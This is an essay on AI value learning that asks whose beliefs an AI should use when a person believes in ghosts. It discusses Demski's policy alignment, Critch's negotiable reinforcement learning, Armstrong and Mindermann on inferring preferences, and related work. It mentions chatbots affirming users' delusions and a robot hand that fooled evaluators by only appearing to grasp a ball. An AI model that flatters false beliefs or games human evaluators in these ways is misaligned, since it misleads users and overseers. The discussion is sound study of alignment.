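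One difference is that Conan Doyle was pretending and Carla is not. Kripke, who also explains fiction as pretence, thought his account would apply to honest mistakes with suitable changes. A bigger difference is that Lewis's second analysis uses shared beliefs from when the story originated, while the commenter's AI would use one person's beliefs after improving them. If Carla had always privately thought that ghosts enjoy an audience, Lewis's method would still use the town's beliefs instead of hers.

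The method also has the problem with impossible suppositions. Lewis accepted that everything is vacuously true in a blatantly impossible story, such as one about a man who squares the circle. If ghosts are impossible, we would have to add impossible worlds here as well to say anything more useful about them.

#### Two villages

Suppose the people of one village call their dead by name every autumn and set out food, because they believe the dead are lonely. In the next village, nobody speaks the names of the dead, because people there believe that the dead want peace and that hearing their names drags them back.

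By Lewis's second analysis, it is true in the first village's stories that calling the dead pleases them, and true in the second village's stories that it torments them. These statements are compatible, just as two novels are compatible if vampires can cross running water in only one of them. Without the phrase "in the stories", however, there is no fact for the villages to be right or wrong about. An AI that serves one person from each village can do different things for each of them.

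Elena's mother is from the first village and her father is from the second, and she wants her AI to help her look after the dead on both sides. It can remind her to call her mother's parents by name and to avoid naming her father's. But her brother, who died as a child, belonged to both villages. If the villages count as one community, neither belief about the dead is shared by more or less everyone in it, so Lewis's method gives no answer about her brother's wishes, just as it gives none about Lestrade's blood type.

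If Elena has her own view about what he would want, the AI can use it. If she does not, it might give each village's belief a weight of one half. Suppose that calling her brother's name is worth 10 units if the first village is right and −50 if the second is. The average is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20

so the AI would advise her not to call him. This may be a reasonable compromise between her parents' customs, but it is not an estimate of what her brother wants. No further research could improve the weights, because there is no fact for the research to find. The AI could learn more by asking Elena how she would like to remember him.

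### Values as fictional things

In a later essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a strange object they call a "squirgle". A computer program generated the video, so no real squirgle exists. Viewers can still recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will stay where it is, and discover a scratch they had not noticed. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that treating the images as pictures of one object helps viewers describe and predict them compactly. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, although the words and films that depict him refer to nothing in the world.

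Wentworth and Lorell claim that a person's values are like this too. Here the screen is the stream of reward signals in the person's brain, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as evidence about what the person values. If a single consistent set of values would explain those signals compactly, the person has such values and can be wrong about them. Someone who believes they want power by any means may find they recoil from hurting people to get it, and conclude that they had misjudged their values.

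The essay is about values themselves, not the things people value. It can explain how Carla might be right or wrong about whether she cares about ghosts, but it does not imply that there is a fact about what ghosts enjoy. She might have a stable wish for ghosts to be happy without having a settled idea of what would make them happy.

But one can apply the same test to Carla's ghosts. If everything she has said about them over twenty years fits a few consistent characters, an AI can learn about those characters as a reader learns about Harry Potter. If she says they love incense when she is cheerful and hate it when she is sad, her moods predict her remarks better than any description of the ghosts would, and there is little to learn about the ghosts. Wentworth and Lorell likewise accept that if reward signals do not fit any consistent set of values, the sceptic about values is right. A commenter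 on their essay raised a related doubt about a fictional universe that its inventor half remembers and keeps changing, where it is unclear whether there is anything to be right about.

Carla's model treats the ghosts' tastes as a fact, but her confidence does not settle whether there is one. In a discussion of the preceding post, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, one reply distinguishes whether there is a fact about something from whether a person's model treats it as though there were.

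A reply under the Harry Potter essay goes further and claims that any latent variable can be read as a fact about some fictional world. Its example is the temperature of a gas. In a simple model, even someone who knew the velocity of every particle would remain slightly uncertain about the temperature. But one can imagine a computer program that stores an exact temperature and generates the velocities from it. In the world of that program, the temperature is a definite fact that one could look up.

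The same can be done for ghosts. A program based on Carla's world model would record whether each ghost it generated liked or disliked incense, and one could look that up. But if the program ran ten times and generated one ghost each time, the ghost would like incense in about eight runs, and nothing in Carla's model makes any one run the correct one.

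## Whether the AI should rely on the person's beliefs or its own

An AI deciding whether to burn incense needs a probability that ghosts exist, even if there is no fact about what ghosts would enjoy. Suppose Carla puts that probability at 0.9 and the AI puts it at 0.001. In the earlier example, burning the incense gains 44 units by her figure and loses 0.95 by the AI's. Demski argues that the AI should use Carla's figure, even though its own seems the natural choice because it knows more. This assumes that "her beliefs" includes what she would conclude from everything the AI has learned.

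### Trust as part of a prior

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski considers a person who reasons perfectly and has an AI to help them. This person prefers the plan with the highest expected utility, calculated from their own utility function and their own probabilities. An AI that uses the person's utility function but its own probabilities will sometimes choose a different plan, which the person will consider worse.

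Wentworth substitutes the AI's model for the person's because the person's model may predict poorly. Demski replies that this is no argument from the person's point of view. An AI that has learned someone's utility function perfectly but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese could make terrible plans. The person can't rule this out just by being told that the AI has a better model, because they need a reason to believe it.

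If they do have a reason, their prior already reflects it. Suppose Carla thinks the AI would report "there are no ghosts" with probability 0.99 if there were none, and with probability 0.05 if there were some. After she hears the report, the two possibilities have weights of

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for ghosts

0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for no ghosts

and her confidence in ghosts falls from 90% to 31%. An AI that used her prior would make the same adjustment, since it knows what it reported and what she would conclude from that. The more she trusts it, the closer it comes to acting on its own model. Demski concludes that nothing is lost by giving the AI her prior as well as her utility function, and that learning people's priors is as much a part of alignment as learning their values.

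Suppose Carla thinks that sceptics trained the AI and that it would deny that ghosts exist whether or not they did. She then learns nothing from its report, and her confidence stays at 90%. If the AI drops the incense anyway, she has the same complaint as the person whose AI believes in a cheese moon. An outsider may be sure that the AI is right about ghosts and wrong about the moon, but Carla has to judge both claims using what she knows.

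"Nothing is lost" is therefore true by Carla's standards, but something may be lost by the AI's, even when she trusts it a good deal. At 31%, and with her ideas about what ghosts enjoy unchanged, burning incense still gains her about 15 units, so the AI would burn it even though doing so is not worthwhile by its own figure. Demski's argument assumes that the person's standards are the ones that count.

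When he proposed something similar in an earlier post, readers objected strongly because human beliefs are often confused and irrational. He later answered that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection. A reader of his comment had been inclined to see the whole pointers problem as one of deferral, so that solving it would mean specifying when the person defers to the AI's model and which of the AI's variables then stand in for the person's.

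### The predictor's box

The earlier post is *Policy Alignment* (2018). In it, Demski claims that an AI can know a person's utility function exactly, try to maximise it, and still not be fully aligned with them. He compares two rules for choosing an action a on evidence e. An AI that has learned the person's values, but relies on its own beliefs, maximises

E_AI[u | the AI does a when it has evidence e]

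where u is the person's utility function. Under what Demski calls policy alignment, the AI maximises

E_person[u | the AI does a when it has evidence e]

The utility function is the same in both, and only the probabilities differ.

One of his examples, from the discussion under the post, involves a very good predictor. It puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take all of it. The AI then presses a button to take half or all. There is a short proof of exactly what the predictor does, and the AI's designers have included it in a database of theorems that the AI takes for granted from the start.

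An AI that uses its own beliefs treats the amount in the box as fixed. Taking all of it gets more than taking half, whatever the amount, so the AI takes everything. The predictor foresees this and puts in $10.

The AI's owner has not seen the proof. Suppose she thinks the predictor has a 90% chance of being right. By her probabilities, an AI that takes half can expect

0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $5 = $450.50

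and an AI that takes everything can expect

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $109

She would want it to take half, and would go on wanting this as long as she thought the predictor at least 67% likely to be right. An AI that followed her beliefs would leave with $500. (Demski's text has this AI taking all the money, which would defeat the example. A commenter asked whether he had meant half.)

The same commenter doubted that the example was about whose beliefs to use. They thought it showed an AI that was bad at maximising a utility function, and that an AI with a better decision theory could get the $500 using its own beliefs. They also pointed out that a proof of what the predictor does is a proof of what the AI will do, so the AI has nothing left to decide. Demski answered that the AI may not recognise the proof as one about its own action, particularly if the predictor reasons from different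 axioms. He agreed that removing the proof from the AI's starting beliefs would help, but then somebody has to decide how much else to remove, because an AI with too little knowledge can't work out what its options lead to. He suggested that the right place to stop is the person's own beliefs.

The box example shows that knowing more can leave an AI worse off, but it has little bearing on ghosts, because the box is filled according to what the AI will do and nobody expects ghosts to behave that way. In another of Demski's examples, which is closer to the ghost case, the AI's evidence suggests that a plan would do a great deal of good, but people think it would do harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that relies on its own beliefs goes ahead, while a policy-aligned AI does not. Demski concedes that the first AI might have prevented this situation, because it would know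 that people like to be consulted about big decisions.

A policy-aligned AI also needs its own beliefs, if only to work out what the person believes. Demski thinks this is less dangerous. The AI can still go wrong by misjudging Carla, but if it knows that she would strongly oppose a plan, its confidence in the plan doesn't matter.

### Objections to using the person's beliefs

One commenter on the post imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how, and said it should surely buy the ticket even if its owner would rather it didn't. Demski replied that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's record. If she believes it is usually right when it claims to know the numbers, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the AI will buy one. If she thinks it tends to be deluded about lotteries, she has no reason to want it to act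 on its delusions.

In this example, very little trust is enough. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, she should approve of the purchase as long as she gives the AI more than one chance in 500,000 of being right. The two rules lead to different choices when acting on a mistake would cause a large loss, as it would if an AI sold Grace's land because it was sure that no ancestors were watching over it.

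Another commenter did not want an AI that does what people think they would prefer, because the point of having an AI is that it is cleverer than they are and can achieve things they would never have thought of. Demski answered that a policy-aligned AI can also do this. It can search through far more plans than a person could, and it can use any method of forming beliefs that the person trusts more than their own judgement, or would trust under conditions the AI can check. For example, someone who trusts a planning program at work would want the AI to run it and report the answer, but the AI would not use a program the person didn't trust. He admitted that people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

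The disagreement is sharpest over an AI whose beliefs happen to be perfect. Demski points out that people would have no reason to trust it. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and try to shut it down, so by his definition it is aligned only if it can justify its beliefs in a way they understand. The commenter with the lottery ticket would be happy with such an AI even if it couldn't justify its beliefs, but agreed that nobody knows how to build one. Demski is asking when people have good grounds to hand over a decision, while the commenter is asking whether the decision would turn out well. Carla could consistently want both good grounds and a good outcome, but an AI that has good evidence about ghosts and no way to convince her can't give her both.

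#### Whether probabilities are objective

Wei Dai thought the post had overlooked the most important consideration, which is what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, an AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior and rely on that. If they instead express how much a person cares about each possible world, the AI may have to learn that person's prior.

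On the objective view, Carla's 0.9 is a bad estimate, and correcting it helps her just as correcting Fred's mistake about the diamond helps him. On the other view, part of the 0.9 may reflect how much she cares about worlds with ghosts, and an AI that replaced it with 0.001 would overrule what she values. Dai was unsure which view is right. He was also so confused about what his own prior should be that he doubted it contained anything he would want an AI to adopt uncritically.

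Demski replied that someone who knows they are confused about probability expects good philosophical arguments to change their mind. An AI that used their prior would take this into account and might spend a lot of effort looking for such arguments. But he also said he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, which he did not accept entirely. Under that theory, an agent follows the plan that looked best by its initial beliefs. It is unclear whether anyone's beliefs at a given moment contain something worth fixing permanently. That doubt applies to Carla more than to most people, since she formed her beliefs about ghosts as a child and has never examined them closely.

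A third commenter proposed a compromise for anyone who had to build something now. The AI would maximise the person's utility by its own beliefs, but ask the person for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from the best choice under their beliefs. For Carla, skipping the incense would be 44 units worse by her own figure, so the AI would ask. It would not need to ask about a free choice between two dinner dates. The compromise does not cover cases where there is no time to ask, but decisions about ghosts can usually wait.

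### How an AI with the person's prior can do better than the person

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should use the person's prior, because running the AI ought to be rational from the person's point of view. She noticed that this creates a puzzle, because an AI that infers someone's prior and utility function from their behaviour has to assume that they act more or less optimally given what they believe. If Carla is already doing nearly the best she can by her own prior, an AI with the same prior and goals should have nothing to add.

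Kosoy's answer is that the AI can observe and do things that Carla can't. People also expect an advanced AI to be cleverer than they are, and Kosoy treats cleverness as a special case of being able to observe and do more. If the AI has a computer, choosing which program to run is another action, and reading the output is another observation.

Carla, for instance, has a view about what it would mean if a reliable program found that the creaks in her house follow the humidity. Her prior contains that view even if nobody runs the program. The AI runs the program and draws the conclusion that she would draw from the result.

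Kosoy's puzzle assumes that people act nearly optimally, but nobody does. Much of the help an AI could give a real person would come from correcting ordinary mistakes, such as treating a creak as stronger evidence when they are tired.

### When two people disagree

So far the AI has served one person. If it serves a household, there is a mathematical result about whose beliefs it should use. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people who jointly own a machine and disagree both about what they want and about how the world works. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each judges a policy by their own beliefs.

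Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if there are two fixed starting weights, w₁ and w₂, such that after seeing observations o and having taken actions a, the machine always picks the next action to maximise

w₁ × P₁(o | do(a)) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o | do(a)) × E₂[U₂]

The subscripts mark the two people, and each expectation is conditional on what the machine has seen and done so far. The formula averages each person's utility U using that person's own beliefs, as Demski would want. But each term also contains P(o | do(a)), the probability that the person gave to what the machine has observed, so the person who predicted those observations better gains influence.

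In Critch's example, Alice and Bob's robot is about to divide a cake. Each of them gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy. Critch describes a robot that follows it as a device for settling bets, and he shows that no robot with fixed weights can carry it out.

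#### A silent night

Suppose Carla shares her house with Omar, who does not believe in ghosts, and their AI starts by giving them equal weight. Carla thinks there is a 0.9 chance of a noise in the attic tonight, and Omar thinks there is a 0.1 chance. The night is silent. Carla had given silence a probability of 0.1 and Omar had given it 0.9, so their weights are now in the ratio

0.5 × 0.1 : 0.5 × 0.9

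which leaves Carla with 0.1 and Omar with 0.9.

In the morning, the AI can either burn incense, which is worth 40 units by Carla's beliefs and nothing to Omar, or seal a draughty window, which is worth 10 units to Omar and nothing to Carla. With equal weights, incense would have won by 20 to 5. After the silence, the window wins by 9 to 4. The AI still uses Carla's beliefs to estimate what incense is worth to her, and the estimate is still 40 units, but the AI now gives it less weight.

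She had good reason to agree to this arrangement. A noise would have raised her weight to 0.9, so by her own probabilities she expected an average weight of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Omar expected 0.82 as well.

If Carla makes the same forecast for the next night and that night is silent too, her weight falls to about 0.01. If the first silence instead makes her less sure, and she gives a noise only a 0.6 chance on the second night, her weight falls to about 0.05. Someone who learns from evidence therefore loses influence more slowly than someone who doesn't. If Carla had given a noise a probability of 1, one silent night would have reduced her weight to zero, and no later noise could have restored it.

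This happened in a small experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018). A simulated agent moves around a grid on behalf of two owners, who want it to reach different goals. The first owner believes that every move succeeds, and the second believes that moves go astray 20% of the time. In a world where every move did succeed, the agent set off towards the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight successful moves. The second owner had given eight successes in a row a probability of about 17%. In a world where moves could go astray, the first move did, the first owner's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for the second owner's goal.

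Desai and colleagues also estimated how each owner would rate their prospects over time, because an owner who sees they are losing may want to end the agreement. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply.

The weights apply to everything a person wants. After a few silent nights, Carla would have less say over the heating and her sister's visits as well as over incense, although her judgement about heating may be excellent. Critch accepts that it is odd to give someone's values more weight because they made good predictions. He compares it to having a single belief about which of two packages is right, where each package combines an account of how the world works with a set of goals. People usually think it is a mistake to mix facts and values like this, but he suggests it may be what happens when someone feels that experience has answered a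 moral question.

#### Ghosts that make no predictions

Now suppose Carla thinks ghosts never leave any trace. Like Omar, she then attributes the noises to the timber, so she expects them exactly as often as he does. Every night, they both give the same probability to what the AI observes, so their weights stay at 0.5 each, and incense wins by 20 to 5 every morning for as long as they live there. Critch states that the weights stay fixed for people who share all their beliefs, but the same follows from his formula if they disagree only about things the machine will never observe.

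A believer whose ghosts make noises can therefore lose nearly all her influence within two nights, while one whose ghosts do nothing keeps hers permanently. This gives Carla a motive to say that her ghosts are silent. Critch notes that his result leaves open how to get people to report their beliefs honestly. It also leaves open what the starting weights should be, since a machine that served only Carla and ignored Omar would be Pareto optimal too.

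In a similar case in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy contrasts caring about people in Africa, whose existence and well-being someone can measure, with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to anything. She suggests attaching value only to states that differ in some observable way. An AI built like this would give Carla's silent ghosts no weight, because a world where they are happy and a world where they are miserable would count as the same state. That removes the permanent spending on incense, but it does so by ruling out Carla's value in advance, without showing that she is wrong about ghosts.

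### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Critch assumes that if two people both prefer a policy, they should have it. Economists call this the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that the principle is too broad. People can prefer the same thing for different reasons, and sometimes their reasons can't all be good. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and says it gives no one else a reason to go along with the shared preference. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

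The people Mongin has in mind can all defend their preferences, so he does not assume that anyone is irrational. The problem comes from how their reasons combine. He thinks someone who decides for a group should know why its members prefer what they do, and use those reasons as well as the preferences themselves.

Suppose Carla and Omar both want to lock the attic, though each would lose storage worth 12 units. Carla is 90% sure that a ghost up there wants privacy, and giving it privacy would be worth 20 units to her. Omar doesn't care about ghosts, but he is 90% sure that the floor is unsafe, and avoiding a fall would be worth 20 units to him. Each expects to gain 18 − 12 = 6 units. But Carla thinks there is only a 10% chance that the floor is unsafe, and Omar thinks there is only a 10% chance that the ghost exists. Each therefore believes that the other is giving up 12 units for an expected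 benefit of 2, a net loss of 10. By either person's beliefs, the two together should expect to lose 4 units.

An AI that relied on each person's own beliefs would lock the attic, but one that cared about how things turn out for them would at least mention the disagreement before locking it.

#### A criterion that does not pick a winner

Locking the attic is a bad idea by both Carla's beliefs and Omar's, so the AI can reject it without deciding who is right. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) turns this into a general test. An option is "belief-neutral inferior" if it gives a lower expected total welfare than another option under every weighted average of the beliefs of the people involved.

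Their main illustration is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Joe gave natural down a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. The loser would pay $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected to make

0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35

But the $100 only moves from one of them to the other, and the pillow is destroyed whoever wins, so together they are certain to lose $50.

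Critch's cake example has the same probabilities, but the test gives the opposite result. Giving the whole cake to one person produces 30 units in total, whatever colour the robot sees, while cutting it in half produces 40. If Alice and Bob count equally, the bet they both prefer is worse than cutting the cake in half under every mixture of their beliefs. Similarly, Carla and Omar each expected a weight of 0.82 in their AI's decisions, although the two weights can't add up to more than 1.

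Critch could answer that he is solving a different problem. He wants people, or countries, who disagree to be willing to share one machine instead of building rival ones, and they will use their own beliefs to decide whether to share. It doesn't matter what the machine ought to do if nobody agrees to build it. This is a good answer for two governments negotiating over a powerful AI. It is less persuasive for an AI that already looks after Carla and Omar and can see that they agree only because their beliefs differ.

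Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that whoever applies the test is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted. Joe and Bob might have bet for fun, and the entertainment could have been worth losing a pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking them. The test also often gives no answer. For example, if Bob had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public, the bet would have been a good idea by his beliefs and a bad one by Joe's.

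Carla's incense is a case of this sort. The net gain from burning it is 50p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 0.02. Her 0.9 and the AI's 0.001 lie on opposite sides of that threshold, so a test that considers every probability between them can't settle whether to burn it. The usual alternative in economics is to assume that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities and uses those. Brunnermeier and colleagues object that the decision-maker often has no better way of finding them than anyone else. An AI with good explanations for creaks and apparitions may well be able to judge better than Carla whether there are noisy ghosts. It has no such advantage with ghosts that leave no trace, where it can offer only a different prior.

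### Chatbots and users with false beliefs

A chatbot faces a small version of this choice when a user tells it something untrue, for example that the dead are sending him messages. It can reply as if the messages were real, say that it doesn't believe in them, or explain what believers take such messages to mean without adopting the belief itself.

Experiments on whether chatbots go along with delusions test how they respond to a user's present beliefs. A chatbot that agrees with the man about his radiator is following the policy that sets p to whatever he now thinks. Such a result is a reason to worry about that policy, but not evidence against using extrapolated beliefs or against Demski's proposal, because neither tells an AI to repeat what the user has just said. If the man would give up the idea once he understood how air gets trapped in heating pipes, an AI using his extrapolated beliefs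 would not act on the messages, and might well start by telling him about the pipes.

To test extrapolation, researchers would need to compare the chatbot's answer with what the user would believe after learning more, which they can't observe directly. They could approximate it by following people who later changed their minds and asking which of the chatbot's replies they now endorse. This would leave out people who never change their minds, for whom the choice between their beliefs and the AI's matters most.

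## Whether an AI can tell what a person believes about ghosts from what they value

The calculations so far have treated Carla's beliefs and values as known numbers. A real AI would have to infer them from what she says and does, and many combinations of belief and value can produce the same behaviour.

### Three reasons to burn incense

One of Demski's readers pointed out that people who say they burn incense for ghosts may do it to fit in or because they like the smell. The fact that ghosts don't exist isn't enough to show that people have these other motives, because a false belief in ghosts can explain the behavior as well as a true one could. But an outsider may not be able to tell which of the three explanations is correct.

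Once an AI has ruled out ghosts, how it should help a person depends on why they act as they do. Suppose it buys incense for Hana, who burns a stick every evening. If she does it for the ghosts, the AI should tell her what it has found and perhaps stop buying incense. If she does it to fit in with her neighbours, the AI should keep buying it for as long as they burn it. If she likes the smell, the AI could look for a better brand.

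The table compares two of these readings, with invented numbers.

| Reading | What Hana believes | What she values | Most she would pay now | Most she would pay if sure there were no ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the ghosts | Ghosts exist with probability 0.9, and incense makes them 50 percentage points more likely to be happy | Happy ghosts, worth 100 units | 45 | 0 |
| For the smell | There are almost certainly no ghosts | The smell, worth 45 units | 45 | 45 |

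Both readings predict that Hana buys incense whenever it costs less than 45 units, so an AI that has only watched her shopping can't tell which is right. It would learn more by watching her when she has a cold and can't smell anything, or when she visits a house she thinks has no ghosts. But this assumes she acts sensibly on her beliefs.

### What behaviour reveals without assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little an AI can learn without an assumption of this kind. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R says how much the person values each action in each situation, and the planner p turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including any biases. A pair fits the person if

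p(R) = π

where π, the person's policy, says what they would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help.

Any reward function fits, as long as one chooses a suitable planner. All of these accounts predict Hana's behaviour perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to act as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
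- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Choosing the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, may not lead an AI to a believable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying p to R in any pair that fits generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each account in the list is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as an account can be. A believable account has to add a great deal, such as which of Hana's purchases were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is longer, but they do not prove it.

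Simplicity also fails to rule out the opposite of the right answer. If the planner p and the reward function R are the believable account of Hana, another account reverses R and pairs it with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. On this second account, Hana wants the ghosts to be miserable but always acts to bring about the opposite of what she wants. An AI that accepted this account and helped her competently would work against everything she cares about.

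A reader of Demski's post did not think the reversed account described a possible person. In the reader's view, a drive that always pushes someone towards ice cream is a drive for ice cream, and it makes no sense to call it a hatred of ice cream that constantly defeats itself. This is a good reply to the reversed planner, but it doesn't work if the reversal is in a belief. Someone who burns incense to drive ghosts away, because they think ghosts hate the smoke, is as rational as someone who burns it to please ghosts.

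Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

They suggest looking at how Alice reached her decision, to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But an observer would first need to know which patterns in her brain stand for the cards and which for Bob, and this is a version of the pointers problem. It would be easier to watch Alice play when she knows what Bob is holding. Hana can't be tested this way, because nobody can show her what ghosts enjoy.

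The result still allows an AI to learn values, but only with what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

### Watching people whose goals are known

If people act almost optimally given what they believe, and an observer knows what someone is trying to do, a consistent error suggests a false belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to infer what people believed about a set of controls. Their program learned a user's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then used those beliefs to work out what the user wanted in new tasks.

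The first tests used simulated users. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares with the wrong idea of what each button did. The program recovered these beliefs more accurately when it had seen the user aim for more targets. With only one target, a belief that all the buttons led straight there could explain every move. A standard method that assumed the user understood the buttons could not learn what the user wanted, but it succeeded once it had the recovered beliefs.

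Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each action, the program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

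The experiment shows that an AI can sometimes separate a person's false belief from their goal and help with the goal. But the beliefs were simple, and Reddy and colleagues found that learning them was usually too difficult when the goals were unknown. In the grid, a rival method that learned beliefs and goals together did better than chance but much worse than their own method.

Some of Hana's goals are known. She certainly wants her keys, so if she thinks a ghost hides them, the places where she looks reveal something about her beliefs. The Lunar Lander program could take players where they meant to go because the landing site existed, but an AI can't help Hana make a ghost happy in the same way if there are no ghosts.

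Other methods infer goals and beliefs together but restrict what the beliefs can be. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a model that weights every combination of goal and starting situation by how likely it makes the observed actions. To simplify the calculation, the model assumes that the person knows their surroundings perfectly, so it cannot represent someone who believes in a ghost that isn't there.

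### Learning values from mistaken judgements

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that the AI knows what a person believes, and ask when the person's ratings reveal what they value. They study this because people often misjudge what an AI has done. In an experiment they cite, evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. An AI that knew the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, not the appearance of it.

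In their model, a person's rating is a sum over features. Each term multiplies how strongly the person believes a feature is present by how much they value it. One of their examples is a child who rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
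| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Let n be the value of non-linear storytelling and m the value of moral lessons. Stories 2 and 4 give

n + m = 1

3n + 2m = 4

so n is 2 and m is −1. Story 1 then shows that the child values rule-breaking at −2, and story 3 that the child values scariness at 1. Four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any other story.

Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs "complete" if all the values that fit the person's ratings agree about everything that could happen. In another of their examples, someone rates computer code and overlooks a security flaw. If they never notice a flaw in anything they rate, an AI can't learn from their ratings how they feel about flaws, and it might conclude that they like them. If they also rate one piece of code with a flaw they do notice, the AI can learn how they feel about flaws, even if they still overlook the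 first one.

The same method can separate Hana's reasons for burning incense. Suppose she rates an evening with incense at home at 10 and always believes that it pleases the ghosts there. The values of the smell and of pleasing the ghosts add up to 10, but the AI can't tell how much each contributes. She also burns incense at a friend's house, which she thinks has no ghosts, and rates that evening at 2. If nothing else about the evenings matters to her, the AI can infer that the smell is worth 2 to her and pleasing the ghosts is worth 8, so incense would be worth 2 to her in a world without ghosts.

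This works only because the AI knows where Hana thinks there are ghosts. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing a broader model of belief, provided it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. If the broader model is also complete, the AI will still infer the right values. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

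### Asking, and the ghosts that leave no trace

It would be much easier to ask Hana why she burns incense, and whether she would still do it if there were no ghosts. A sincere answer could settle what she believes about ghosts, which an AI could not do from years of her shopping receipts.

Asking people what they value doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because speaking is also behaviour. Someone might say "I want the ghosts to be happy" because they mean it, or because they always say the opposite of what they want. An AI could sensibly assume that people usually mean what they say, but it couldn't establish this from their behaviour alone.

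In practice, it matters more that people can be wrong or inconsistent about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Hana may say the incense is for the ghosts because her mother always said so. Her answer is good evidence, but the AI should still compare it with what she does.

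Beliefs about ghosts are hardest for an AI to learn when the ghosts are supposed to leave no trace. If Hana thinks ghosts make noises, her belief affects what she expects to hear and how she would bet on it, and the AI can observe both without knowing how much she cares about ghosts. If she thinks they never affect anything, her belief influences only what she does for their sake, which also depends on how much she cares. A strong belief and mild concern can lead to the same offering as a weak belief and intense concern. No bet about such ghosts could ever be settled, so the AI has little to go on except what she says.

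#### When the AI does not need to separate them

The AI may not always need to know which part is belief and which is value. Suppose Hana is perfectly rational and burns incense only for the ghosts. It gains her 49 units if ghosts exist and costs her 1 if they don't. If she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they exist, the expected gain is

0.9 × 49 − 0.1 × 1 = 44

Now suppose instead that she thinks the chance is only 0.5, but everything that happens in a world with ghosts matters nine times as much to her. The expected gain is then

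0.5 × 441 − 0.5 × 1 = 220

which is exactly five times as large. The same is true of every other choice she could face, so both versions of Hana always choose the same option. They also respond to evidence in the same way, because it multiplies the odds of ghosts by the same factor for both. Even complete knowledge of her behaviour could not reveal which version is correct.

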